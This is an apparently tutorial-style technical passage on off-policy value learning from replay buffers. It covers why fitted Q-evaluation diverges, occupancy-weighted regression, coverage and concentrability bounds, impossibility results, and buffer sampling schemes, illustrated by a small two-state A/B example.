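In the first row, the Bellman step reduces the error, but the fit cancels that reduction. In the second, the Bellman step increases the error, and the fit can't fully reverse the increase. The last row is the only one where both steps reduce the same quantity.

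### Evaluating "stay" from other data

Let the behaviour policy go back from B with probability b, and let the program sample uniformly from a long run. For every b transitions from (A,go), the buffer then has b from (B,back) and 1−b from (B,stay). Both targets that involve w equal 2γw, and least squares gives

w_new = [b × 2γw + 2(1−b) × 2γw] / [b + 4(1−b)] = γ (4−2b)/(4−3b) × w

The multiplier is 0.953 at b = 0.2, exactly 1 at b = 1/3, 1.08 at b = 0.5 and 1.8 at b = 1. Above b = 1/3, any non-zero starting value of w grows without limit, and so does u = 1 + γw. At b = 0.5, an initial error is about 2,200 times larger after 100 rounds. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes exact frequencies. Coverage is not the problem at b = 0.5 either, since each of the three pairs supplies a third of the data.

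The divergence requires a model with shared parameters, bootstrapping, and data from another policy, a combination that Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* state the rule as "any two are OK, but not all three". In the example, removing any one of them prevents divergence. A table, which has no shared parameters, converges at every b strictly between 0 and 1. Without bootstrapping, fitting w to the actual returns of "stay", which are 0 from both pairs, gives w = 0. With data that match the occupancy of "stay", each round multiplies w by 0.924, so w shrinks toward 0.

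### The classic examples

At b = 0.5, this calculation reproduces a two-state example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1996. Both states lead to the second, all rewards are zero, and the features are 1 and 2. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a variant that learns by small steps instead of full regressions. Each update moves the parameter away from zero by an amount proportional to 0.97 times its current value. Zero is still a fixed point and the right answer, but the parameter never reaches it unless it starts there.

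*Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses an example with features 1 and 3, uniform data and γ = 0.99, so the multiplier is 0.99 × 12/10 = 1.188. The paper proves that the update becomes a contraction again if the targets sum rewards over enough steps before bootstrapping, because n steps weight the bootstrapped value by γ^n instead of γ. This takes 19 steps in the paper's example and two in the A/B example at b = 0.5, where 0.81 × 1.2 = 0.972. But the extra steps must follow the target policy, so with a mixed buffer the program would have to either use only the stretches in which the behaviour policy happened to stay or reweight the others.

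Baird's 1995 example has seven states: a hub and six spokes. One action, "solid", leads to the hub, and the other, "dashed", leads to a random spoke. The target policy always takes the solid action. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) uses a version in which the behaviour policy takes the solid action with probability 1/7, which spreads the data evenly over the states. All rewards are zero. *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) reports 100 trials of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts the parameters a little after each transition, and the estimates diverged to infinity. TDC, a variant that adds a correction to the update, reached an error below 0.01 after 100,000 steps.

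Baird's model has eight parameters for seven states and can represent any set of values, so an exact regression in each round would behave like a table. The instability comes from the partial steps, because a step that updates one state's value also changes the values of other states that share its parameters. The data distribution determines how often this happens in each direction. A model can therefore satisfy Bellman completeness and still diverge when trained with partial steps, as is common, although deep networks rarely diverge outright in experiments.

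Even if learning converges, the fitted values can be far from the true ones. In *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (2011), Kolter gives an example with two states, each leading to either state with probability one half. The discount factor is 0.99 and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The model has a single parameter w and features 1 and 1.05 + ε, so w = 1 is almost exactly right. With ε = 0.001 and the target policy's own distribution, which puts half the data on each state, the fixed point is w = 0.998. With 70 per cent of the data on the first state it is 1.31, with 71 per cent it is 3.68, and near 71.1 per cent it grows without bound. Least-squares methods, which solve for the fixed point directly, would return such an answer with no sign of divergence.

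A theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy rules this out when the data come from the target policy's stationary distribution. The error of the fixed point is then at most 1/(1−γ) times the smallest error the model can achieve, which is a factor of 100 in Kolter's example. Kolter proves a similar bound for every data distribution under which averaging a function in the class over next states and then projecting the result back onto the class never increases the function's norm. The bound becomes looser as the data move away from the stationary distribution. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the A/B example, only b = 0 satisfies it, but evaluation converges for every b below 1/3.

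### Weighting the regression by occupancy

Both steps shrink the error when the regression uses the target policy's frequencies, so one remedy is to reweight the stored data towards those frequencies. Gelada and Bellemare did this for TD updates in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (2019). Van der Laan and Kallus apply the idea to fitted Q-evaluation, changing the regression weights but not the targets.

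Their occupancy starts from the buffer's states, takes actions from the target policy throughout, and uses a discount β that may differ from γ. It obeys a flow equation like the one for d^π:

d_β = (1−β) ξ + β d_β P_π

Here ξ pairs the buffer's states with the target policy's actions, and d_β P_π is the distribution one step after d_β. The program multiplies each squared error by the density ratio d_β/d^D, which it estimates once and reuses in every round.

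The proof of convergence is short. Let h be the difference between two Q-functions. Rewards cancel, so the Bellman step turns h into γ P_π h, where P_π h averages h over the next state and action. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the mean of (P_π h)² under d_β is at most the mean of h² one step later. By the flow equation, β d_β P_π is nowhere larger than d_β, so the mean of h² one step later is at most 1/β times its mean under d_β. Taking the square root and multiplying by γ gives

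‖γ P_π h‖ ≤ (γ/√β) ‖h‖

with both lengths weighted by d_β. The projection now uses the same norm and can't lengthen anything, so each complete round contracts by γ/√β. This is below 1 whenever β is above γ². The natural choice β = γ gives √γ, or 0.949 at γ = 0.9. A larger β brings the factor closer to γ but tends to make the weights more variable, because the occupancy then reaches further from the buffer's states.

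For the A/B data at b = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the restart distribution has a third of its weight on A, so the occupancy of (A,go) is 0.1/3 = 0.033 and that of (B,stay) is 0.967. Each pair makes up a third of the buffer, so the weights are 0.1 for (A,go), 2.9 for (B,stay) and 0 for (B,back). The multiplier for w drops from 1.08 to 0.908, below the guaranteed bound of 0.949. Because (B,back) has zero weight, the regression no longer determines u. This doesn't affect the evaluation of "stay", which never goes back, but the program learns nothing about going back.

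This weighting also bounds the fixed point's error, which is at most 1/(1−γ/√β) times the error of the best approximation in the class. With β = γ, this factor is about 19 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99, so the bound rules out Kolter's unlimited error but still allows a large one. If the class contains the true Q-function, the fixed point equals it wherever d_β is positive.

### Errors in the weights

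In practice the program has to estimate the ratio. Van der Laan and Kallus show that an error in the weights does damage only in combination with an error in the fit. In each round it adds at most a constant times

‖ (ŵ/w − 1) × (target function − its projection) ‖

to the error, where ŵ is the estimated weight and w the correct one. If the weights are exact, the first factor is zero. If the class is Bellman complete, the second is zero, and the weights hardly matter. Realizability makes the second factor vanish at the true values, so as the estimates approach them, the influence of wrong weights fades too. For sufficiently regular classes, the remaining error is then of a higher order than the error in the weights, for example its square. Ordinary fitted Q-evaluation corresponds to setting every ŵ to 1. Its weight error is the mismatch between the buffer and the target policy, which doesn't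 shrink as the dataset grows.

Training still converges with approximate weights if they are accurate enough. If every weight is within a fraction ε of its correct value, the contraction factor is multiplied by at most √((1+ε)/(1−ε)). With β = γ, it stays below 1 if ε is below (1−γ)/(1+γ), which is 5 per cent at γ = 0.9 and half a per cent at γ = 0.99. Few estimators could be guaranteed to be that accurate, but the condition covers the worst case, and a much rougher correction can stabilise training. In the A/B example, the correct weight on (B,stay) is 29 times that on (A,go), but at b = 0.5 any ratio above 2 is enough for convergence.

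Two other conditions limit the method. The buffer must contain every pair that the target occupancy contains, as with any density ratio. The model class must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is in the class. Linear models satisfy this, but ordinary neural networks of a fixed size do not, so the theorem doesn't cover the models most often used with replay buffers. Without convexity, a small change in the targets can make the closest function change abruptly. For example, if the class contains only two functions, targets on either side of the midpoint project to different functions, however close together the targets are.

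The experiments fit the theory best in small environments, where the program can use exact weights. In an adaptation of Baird's example, unweighted evaluation slowed down or diverged when the behaviour policy was made less likely to take the solid action, while weighted evaluation remained stable. Another experiment used random environments with 100 states, four actions and five possible next states per state-action pair. Its linear model had five features and was realizable but not Bellman complete. Unweighted evaluation diverged at high discount factors, but weighted evaluation did not.

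With estimated weights the benefit was smaller. The experiment used a version of CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with 25,000 transitions per dataset and γ = β = 0.98. Weighting reduced the mean absolute error in the policy's value from 6.000 to 5.148, or 14.2 per cent, and helped in 44 of 50 datasets. Rewards are at most 3 per step, so a value can't exceed 150 and the unweighted error was already modest. The behaviour and target policies used the same rule and differed only in how randomly they applied it. The weighted and unweighted methods both solved directly for their fixed points, so the experiment measures how accurate those fixed points are, not whether repeated fitting would have diverged.

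### From fitted values to a choice of action

Choosing a policy adds a further complication, because the targets depend on which action currently looks best. In fitted Q-iteration, the A/B model has the updates

w_new = γ (2−b)/(4−3b) × max(2w, u), u_new = 1 + γw

At b = 0.2 these converge from any starting point to w = 0.83 and u = 1.75. The value of "back" is 1.75 and the value of "stay" is 1.67, so the program makes the right choice by a narrow margin. The fitted values are still poor. The optimal Q-values for (A,go) and (B,stay) are both 4.74, which the model can't represent because it makes the second twice the first.

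At b = 0.5, where the data are uniform over the pairs, no fixed point exists. If "back" were the better action, the equations would give w = 1.05 and u = 1.95, but then "stay" would have the higher value, 2.10. If "stay" were better, they would give w = 0 and u = 1, but then "back" would have the higher value. When the program starts from zero, it switches between the actions for a few rounds. From the fourth round on, "stay" always has the higher value, and w grows by 8 per cent per round. The policy stops changing although the values do not converge, and its return is 0, the worst possible.

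The switch again happens at b = 1/3, so a behaviour policy that takes the better action more often produces a worse learned policy. At b = 1 the buffer comes entirely from the optimal policy, with no example of "stay", but the model still assigns "stay" the value 2w by extrapolating from (A,go). After two rounds from zero, w is 0.9 and u is 1, so the estimated value of "stay" is 1.8. After that, w grows by 80 per cent per round. For b slightly below 1, the few transitions from (B,stay) have too little weight to prevent this growth.

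Santos and colleagues built a four-state environment with the same kind of shared parameter and found that the proportions of the data alone determine how many choices are correct. In their example, Q(s₁,a₁) = w and Q(s₂,a₁) = 1.25w, with rewards of 100 and −35 for the two pairs. The first action is right in s₁ and wrong in s₂, so w must be high enough for one choice and low enough for the other. Both are correct only if w lies between 20 and 24, which happens when the first pair supplies between about 48 and 52 per cent of the two pairs' data. Outside that range at least one choice is wrong, and above about 65 per cent both are. Uniform data therefore give the best policy in this environment but the worst in the A/B example, and no single distribution is safe for every model.

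When the program filled a buffer with its own experience, taking a random action 5 per cent of the time, the Q-values in the four-state environment oscillated. Each change of policy changed the data, which changed the fit and then the policy again. Smaller buffers produced larger swings. With an unlimited buffer, the mismatch with the current policy helped stabilise the Q-values, because old transitions damped the swings by keeping the overall distribution from changing abruptly.

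### Fitting on the current policy's own distribution

Reweighting the buffer to the occupancy of the current greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest fitted value, removes the divergence in evaluation but doesn't ensure a good choice. Suppose the program evaluates each policy fully before it changes to the next. Under "back", only (A,go) and (B,back) have any weight. They have separate parameters, so the fit is exact, with w = 4.74 and u = 5.26. But the fitted value of (B,stay) is then 9.47, so the program switches to "stay". Evaluating "stay" under its own occupancy brings w to 0. Since (B,back) now has no weight, u stays at 5.26; a small weight on that pair would bring u to 1. In either case "back" now has the higher fitted value, so the program switches back and keeps alternating between the two policies.

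Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, trace such behaviour to a conflict between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation makes the values accurate in the states that the current policy visits, but improvement compares those values with the values of states that the policy rarely or never visits. In their examples, a program first chooses between a left path through states B and D and a right path through C and E. B and E must share one value in the model, and C and D must share another. In one example, the program alternates between the paths forever, as above.

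In another example, choosing the policy from the fitted values always ends with the worse path. Going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 0. If the current policy goes right with probability ρ, the fitted value is 3ρ for B and 3ρ−1 for C, so left looks better by 1 for every ρ. This happens even though the evaluation uses complete returns without bootstrapping, the data come from the current policy, and each fixed path has zero error on the states it visits. The rule that any two parts of the deadly triad are safe therefore applies to the stability of evaluation, not to the quality of the policy that a program chooses from the values.

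*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* gives a two-state example in which values fitted to data from the optimal policy produce a suboptimal greedy policy, even though other parameters in the same model would produce the optimal one. Bertsekas, in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes oscillation between policies as typical of TD methods even with a few states, and warns that the policies in the cycle are not guaranteed to be good. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, note that different runs of the same method can end at different policies, possibly including the worst one.

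A partial solution is to make the policy change gradually. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, replace the maximum over actions with a smooth version, whose temperature τ controls how strongly the policy favours the highest-valued action. Close to the optimal solution of this smoothed problem, the Bellman operator behaves almost like the operator that evaluates one fixed policy. Weighting by that policy's occupancy then restores contraction, but only within a region that shrinks as τ falls. Their method starts at a high temperature, where contraction holds from any starting point, and lowers it slowly so that each solution lies inside the region for the next temperature. The final solution must be at least approximately representable, which is not the case for the A/B model at low temperatures.

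In a six-state test with γ = 0.95, regression under the buffer distribution multiplied the error in one direction by −1.19 per round near the solution, and the iteration ended up alternating between two sets of values. Occupancy weighting reduced the largest multiplier to 0.95 in absolute value, and the iteration converged. With 20,000 sampled transitions and estimated weights, the median error was 0.0021, compared with 0.1674 without weighting. In a ten-state test, lowering the temperature gradually worked from all 4,096 starting points, whereas starting directly at τ = 0.03 failed from 190 of them.

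In their CartPole test, weighting combined with gradual cooling raised the return by 5.03 points over unweighted training with the same cooling, and it helped in 29 of 30 datasets. They kept the weights mild by raising each estimated ratio to the power 0.2, which pulls extreme weights towards 1. In a further test on 100 datasets, the power 0.2 raised the return by 5.14 points and 0.5 raised it by 6.88, but the full ratio lowered it by 16.17. In theory, the weights should be the full ratio, but with a finite dataset its estimation noise more than cancelled the benefit of matching the policy's occupancy.

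## What can be guaranteed about a policy learned from a buffer

Errors in learning from a buffer can lower the resulting policy's return below that of the best policy. Small regression errors on the stored state-action pairs limit this loss of return only if errors don't build up too much from round to round and the buffer contains enough of the pairs that the relevant policies visit.

### From value errors to lost return

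Let V^π(s) be the average of Q^π(s,a) over actions drawn from π. The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the gain from taking action a once and following π afterwards.

To compare two policies π and π′, follow π for one step and π′ from then on. This changes the return of π′ by the average advantage A^{π′} of π's first action. What remains of the difference between the policies is γ times the difference between their values at the next state, so the same argument applies again there. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* repeats this step forever. Step t contributes γ^t times the average advantage at the pair π visits at that step, and adding these up gives

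J(π) − J(π′) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) A^{π′}(s,a)

The identity goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). It weights one policy's advantages by the other policy's occupancy. In the A/B environment, staying in B has an advantage of 4.74 − 5.26 = −0.526 under "back". The policy "stay" has an occupancy of 0.9 for that pair, so its return is lower by 10 × 0.9 × 0.526 = 4.74, nine times the loss from staying once.

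Now let π̂ be the policy that takes the action with the highest fitted value f, and let π* be the optimal policy. The identity gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ_s d^{π̂}(s) [Q*(s,π*(s)) − Q*(s,π̂(s))]

The program chose π̂(s) because f is at least as high there as at π*(s), so the bracket can't exceed the error of f at π*(s) plus its error at π̂(s). The first factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a policy's mistakes recur throughout a run.

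A second factor comes from bootstrapping. In each round of fitted Q-iteration, the new values equal the Bellman targets plus a regression error, and the targets already contain γ times the previous round's error. If no round's regression error is larger than e, the total error is at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1−γ). The third factor arises because values can reach R/(1−γ) when rewards lie between 0 and R, and regression errors usually grow with the size of the targets.

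### Changing the distribution

The regression keeps errors small on average over the buffer, but the loss depends on averages over occupancies. For any policy π, define the concentrability coefficient

C^π = max_{s,a} d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a)

This is the largest value of the density ratio. An average error is never larger than the root of the average squared error, and d^π is nowhere more than C^π times d^D, so

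Σ d^π |e| ≤ √( Σ d^π e² ) ≤ √C^π × ‖e‖_D

With uniform data on the three pairs of the A/B environment, the coefficient of "back" is 0.526/0.333 = 1.58. Its square root is 1.26, so the average error along the optimal policy is at most 26 per cent larger than the root-mean-square error on the buffer.

*Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) combines these steps for approximate policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. For squared errors, the eventual loss is at most 2γ√C/(1−γ)² times the evaluation error under the data distribution, where C is a coefficient of this kind. At γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the multiplier is 19,800. An evaluation error of 0.01 therefore permits a loss of 198, although no policy can earn more than 100 if rewards are at most 1. Such bounds show what the loss depends on but seldom predict its size. One factor of 1/(1−γ)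 in the bound can disappear if the policies converge.

Fitted Q-iteration fails in the A/B environment with uniform data despite the coefficient of 1.58. The coefficient limits how much an error grows when the distribution changes, but it doesn't make the original error small. Once the program selects "stay", the root-mean-square misfit between the fitted values and their targets is 0.46w. Because w keeps growing, the error does too, and so does the bound, which multiplies that error by a modest constant.

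Evaluating "stay" on the same data also diverges, although that policy's coefficient is only 2.7. A table would solve both problems, so the buffer contains enough information and the failures come from the method and model.

### Coverage of every policy

Most guarantees for fitted Q-iteration need the buffer to cover more than the optimal policy. The target at a next state s′ uses the maximum over actions, so its error can be as large as the largest error among the actions at s′. Tracing errors back through the rounds therefore means following the actions with the largest errors, which can mean following a different policy at every step.

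Santos and colleagues trace the coefficients researchers have used to cover all these paths. In 2003, Munos introduced the largest ratio of a transition probability P(s′|s,a) to the fraction of the data at s′. This coefficient is small when transitions are very noisy. In a deterministic maze with 10,000 reachable squares, it is at least 10,000 for any data, because some square must hold 1/10,000 of the data or less. Munos replaced it in 2005 with a weighted average over the number of steps a policy has run, which Munos and Szepesvári also used in 2008. This version can be finite when the first is infinite, but it still uses the worst sequence of policies at each number of steps.

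Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler definition. Their C bounds the ratio for every distribution that any policy, even one that changes over time, can produce at a single step. It is 3 for the uniform A/B data, because a run can be at (A,go) or at (B,stay) with certainty. If the class F of candidate functions is finite and Bellman complete, they prove that fitted Q-iteration needs a number of transitions of order

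n = C ln(|F|/δ) / (ε² (1−γ)⁴)

to keep the loss below ε × R/(1−γ) with probability 1−δ. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 raises this by a factor of 10,000 for the same relative loss. In absolute terms the loss scales as √(C/n)/(1−γ)³, with one power of 1/(1−γ) for each of the three causes above.

They also prove that a large C can make learning impossible even with the best possible data. Their environment is a tree in which every action leads to a different branch and only the leaves give rewards. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one that does so slightly more often. With two actions and γ = 0.95, the tree has 20 levels and about a million leaves, and the program has to find the better one. Realizability and completeness both hold, and ln|F| is only about 14. No data distribution makes C small, because some policy reaches each leaf and the data must divide their weight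 among all the leaves.

Some large environments allow a small C. Chen and Jiang consider environments that produce an unlimited variety of images from a few hidden states, such as pictures of a robot's position on a grid. With 100 positions and four actions, some mixture of policies' data has a C of at most 400, however many images exist. A replay buffer is also a mixture of policies' data, but nothing ensures that its C is small. Since it is hard to know beforehand which state-action pairs will matter, Santos and colleagues argue for spreading the data as evenly as possible across them.

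The data often doesn't need to cover every policy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates this with a single choice between a good and a bad action. If the behaviour policy takes the good action 99 per cent of the time, the optimal policy's coefficient is 1.01, but C is 100 because some policy always takes the bad action. A guarantee based on C gets worse as the bad action becomes rarer in the data, even though the right choice remains easy.

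### Coverage of the optimal policy alone

Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, already had a guarantee that depends only on the optimal policy's visits, as *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) emphasises. The performance-difference identity explains this. With π* as the first policy and the current policy π as the second, it reads

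J(π*) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ d^{π*}(s,a) A^π(s,a)

If no action has a large advantage over π in the sampled states, and those states cover the ones π* visits, then π is nearly optimal. But measuring these advantages requires running π, which a program with a fixed buffer can't do.

For a fixed buffer, the flow equation gives a useful alternative. Write Tf for the targets that fitted Q-iteration computes from f. For the policy π̂ that takes the best action according to f,

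J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 1/(1−γ) × [ Σ d^{π*} (Tf − f) + Σ d^{π̂} (f − Tf) ]

The first sum measures how far f falls below its targets along the optimal policy, and C^{π*} controls it. The second measures how far f exceeds its targets along the learned policy π̂. The buffer may not cover π̂ at all, because π̂ is determined only after the fit.

The earlier evaluation of "back" on its own data is an example. The data cover the optimal policy perfectly (C^{π*} = 1), but the model extrapolates a value of 9.47 for the missing pair (B,stay), so the program switches to "stay", the worst choice, whose return is 0.

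Pessimism addresses the second sum. For each policy, the program computes the lowest return consistent with the data, and it then chooses the policy for which this is highest. In the example, rewards are never negative and the buffer has no record of "stay" in B, so the lowest possible return of that action is 0 and the program chooses "back". The program also penalizes actions that were rarely tried. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.70 over 990 trials and another has 0.80 over 10. Subtracting 1/√n from each gives 0.67 and 0.48, so the program picks the first. *A Tutorial* (2025) presents a theorem for linear models showing that, with completeness and pessimism, the program does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, with a shortfall that depends on that policy's own coefficient.

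Density-ratio methods control the first sum without completeness. Suppose the program has a set of candidate weight functions that includes the true ratio w = d^{π*}/d^D. It keeps only those value functions f for which the average of

w(s,a) × [f(s,a) − r − γ max_{a′} f(s′,a′)]

over the buffer is close to zero for every candidate w. With the correct w, this is the average of f − Tf along the optimal policy, and the noise in individual transitions cancels out. The program doesn't need to know which candidate is correct, but the set must contain it and its weights must have an upper limit. For evaluating a fixed policy, van der Laan and Kallus prove that coverage is enough for consistent estimates if one class contains the true values and another the true ratio.

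Both approaches still have to turn a set of plausible value functions into one policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that a common form of pessimism does this badly. Suppose two value functions remain plausible. Under the first, action x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. Under the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. Many methods select the function whose best action has the lowest value, which is the second, and therefore choose y. If the first function is true, this loses 1. Choosing the action with the highest worst-case value instead gives x, which loses at most 0.02.

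### Limits that no algorithm can avoid

Chen and Jiang conjectured that coverage of all policies and realizability would not together be enough for efficient learning, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They constructed environments with S states and two actions in which C is at most 16 and the algorithm has to consider only two candidate functions. These include the true Q-values of every policy, which is much more than realizability requires. Even so, any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^{1/3} transitions can lose a fixed fraction of the largest possible return. For 10³⁰ states, a small number for images, S^{1/3} is ten billion.

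The difficulty comes from over-coverage, which means that the data include states no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. When there are very many states, the algorithm can't learn enough about the transitions to tell which correlations are real. Extra states in the data can therefore do harm even though C stays small.

A replay buffer contains only states that some policy reached, so this theorem doesn't apply to it directly. A second theorem by Foster and colleagues covers data mixed from several policies. The required number of transitions is then of the order of the smallest of S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32} and 2^{1/(1−γ)}. At C = 64, the second term is only 4, so this theorem doesn't rule out efficient learning from a buffer with a small C. At C = 640, the second term is about a million.

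One way to avoid assuming completeness is to require better coverage. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) gives an algorithm that needs only realizability from the function class, but its coverage condition resembles Munos's first coefficient. The algorithm groups states, and its errors spread according to the transitions of the grouped environment, so covering the states and actions that policies reach in the original environment isn't enough. Another way is to model the environment. Chen and Jiang show that if a class of candidate environments contains the true one, completeness needs no separate assumption, because the algorithm can calculate every value function and Bellman target it needs from the candidates.

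Whole runs can also help. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) assumes that the data are complete runs of H steps, that C₀ bounds coverage of all policies, and that a linear model with d features can represent every policy's Q-values. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning a policy with a loss of at most ε then requires on the order of C₀³H⁷d³/ε² runs. Evaluating a given policy requires on the order of C₀⁵H⁷d³/ε² runs and a known behaviour policy. These bounds don't depend on the number of states. With C₀, H and d all equal to 10 and ε = 1, the first bound is 10¹³ runs, so the theorem establishes that learning is possible in principle but is little guide to how much data is needed in practice. It also assumes that a single memoryless policy produced all the runs, whereas a replay buffer mixes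 runs from many policies.

Liu and colleagues prove that covering only the optimal policy isn't enough for a guarantee, even when realizability and completeness hold. In their example, a run begins with a choice between actions u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ. The better action leads through one large group of states to a final state where action z gives a reward of 1. The other leads through a second large group to a final state where z gives 0, one of x and y gives 1, and the other gives −2. The buffer contains u and v equally often, but in the final states it contains only z.

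The optimal policy takes the better first action and then z, so its coefficient is at most 2. Someone who knew all the rewards would lose only Δ by starting with the wrong action, since they could still collect 1 at the end. A program that learns from the buffer can't tell x from y and has to choose z to be safe, so it loses a full reward of 1 if it starts with the wrong action. If it guesses between u and v, it therefore loses about 1/2 on average. When Δ = 0.01, this average loss is fifty times the difference in value between the two actions.

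It is hard to learn from separate transitions where u and v lead. Some samples show u leading to an intermediate state and others show intermediate states leading to a final one, but it takes about √S samples before the same intermediate state is likely to appear in both kinds. Otherwise the program must compare the first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. The proof also covers complete runs, using a longer version of the example in which the smallest of 2^H, √S and 1/Δ² determines how many samples are needed.

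Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that make learning possible again. One is a clear gap in value between the best and second-best action in every state. Another is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty from the objective when the policy departs from a given reference policy. With completeness or a suitable class of density ratios, the loss on the penalised objective falls as √(C^{π*}/n). This requires on the order of 1/ε² samples, down from 1/ε⁴ in an earlier result for regularised learning. However, the multiplier grows roughly as H⁴/α² for a weak penalty of strength α, so the guarantee is weak when the penalty is very weak. Their analysis also gives the first sample guarantee beyond the tabular case for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used offline method that lowers the fitted values of actions missing from the data.

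| Coverage | What the program's classes contain | Data | Efficient learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | Optimal values, with completeness | Transitions | Yes (Chen and Jiang) |
| All policies | The true environment | Transitions | Yes (Chen and Jiang) |
| All policies | Every policy's values | Transitions | No (Foster and colleagues) |
| All policies | Every policy's values, linear model | Whole runs of one policy | Yes (Tkachuk and colleagues) |
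| Optimal policy | Optimal values, with completeness | Transitions or whole runs | No (Liu and colleagues) |
| Optimal policy | The same, plus a value gap or regularisation | Transitions | Yes (Liu and colleagues) |

"No" means that every algorithm fails in some environments unless the amount of data grows with the number of states, or exponentially with another quantity, though a particular buffer may still be useful. Recent work also pursues weaker goals that don't require completeness. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives guarantees for calibrating value estimates without it, and for refining them with complete returns. Its bound for refinement by bootstrapping still includes the distance between the Bellman targets and the functions the method can fit.

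### A buffer that grows during training

The results so far assume a fixed data distribution. Fan and Ramadge analyse an actor-critic method, in which one model (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) chooses actions. After each episode, the program adds the new run to its buffer, refits the critic to the whole buffer and updates the actor. Their theorem bounds the critic's average error for the current policy after N episodes. The average is over starting states and the actions that the buffer's mixture of policies takes there:

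error ≤ sampling terms + 1/(1−γ) × (ε_Q + 2LW)

Here ε_Q is the Bellman error, the average distance on the buffer between the critic's values and their Bellman targets. W measures policy mismatch as the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution of actions into another. If the current policy always steers at 10 degrees and the buffer's policy at 4, the distance is 6 degrees. L is the most a Q-value can change per unit of change in the action.

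The proof compares the critic with the true values of the buffer's mixture policy, then compares those values with the true values of the current policy. Each comparison contributes one LW, and its errors add up along the run, which gives the factor 1/(1−γ). The sampling terms shrink as 1/√N.

The theorem needs no concentrability coefficient because it bounds the critic's error on the buffer's own distribution. It doesn't bound the error at the states the current policy visits, so it doesn't limit how much return the policy loses. The theorem also requires Q-values that change smoothly with the action, values between 0 and R/(1−γ), and actions within a bounded range. These conditions suit continuous control, such as steering, better than a choice among unrelated actions.

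The constants can also make the bound too large to be useful. L can be as large as order 1/(1−γ) if a policy fails to correct a small disturbance, because the effects then last for the rest of the run. With R = 1, γ = 0.99, N = 1,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, one sampling term is 859, although no value can exceed 100. Bringing that term down to 100 takes about 74,000 episodes. The theorem is more useful for its account of how the errors change. Sampling error dominates at first but falls quickly as episodes accumulate, leaving policy mismatch as the larger error, which shrinks only as the policy settles. Fan and Ramadge suggest that this explains why progress is fast early on and slow later.

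They use the same decomposition to argue for sampling each transition with probability proportional to 1/age, where age is the number of steps since it entered the buffer. With one draw per step, a transition from step 10,000 has about 1.4 expected draws by step one million, and one from step 500,000 has about 1.0. Under uniform sampling, the figures are 4.6 and 0.7. Old policies therefore receive less total weight, which reduces the mismatch. The more even draws also reduce the sampling error, which is proportional to √(Σw²)/Σw, where w is a transition's total weight, and is smallest when all the weights are equal.

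The argument about sampling error applies to totals over all of training. At any single moment, 1/age weights are very uneven, so in a buffer of a million transitions they give an average about as precise as 126 equally weighted samples would. The benefit therefore depends on the critic retaining what it learned from earlier draws, which the theorem doesn't establish. In Fan and Ramadge's tests, 1/age sampling outperformed uniform sampling on all five simulated locomotion tasks. So did Emphasizing Recent Experience, an earlier method that draws from progressively more recent parts of the buffer. They show that this method is close to 1/age weighting.

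### Old samples as part of the objective

Old data cause a mismatch when the program uses them to estimate what the current policy would do. RDA2C, the method in *Policy as Data* (Peng, Gordon and Brantley, 2026), instead uses old data to form the next policy. It stores each visited state-action pair with the critic's estimate of its advantage at the time, then bases the next policy on the average of these estimates, giving old and new ones equal weight.

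The performance-difference identity shows why this makes sense. The loss of each past policy π_k is 1/(1−γ) times the average of A^{π_k} along the optimal policy. The average loss over training therefore depends on the advantages of all the past policies, each measured against the policy in use at the time. Choosing actions with a high average advantage over the past rounds is a standard way to keep such a running total low, known as dual averaging. In its exact form, the average for each pair is

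Z(s,a) = Σ_k d^{π_k}(s) A^{π_k}(s,a) / Σ_k d^{π_k}(s)

and the next policy takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Z(s,a)/α), where α controls how random it is.

Suppose the past policies in the A/B environment are "stay" and "back", one round each. In B, going back had an advantage over staying of 1 in the first round and 0.526 in the second. The weights are 0.9 and 0.474, so the weighted average advantage is 0.84. With α = 0.5, the next policy goes back with probability 0.84. Going back was better in both rounds, and the older round adds useful evidence.

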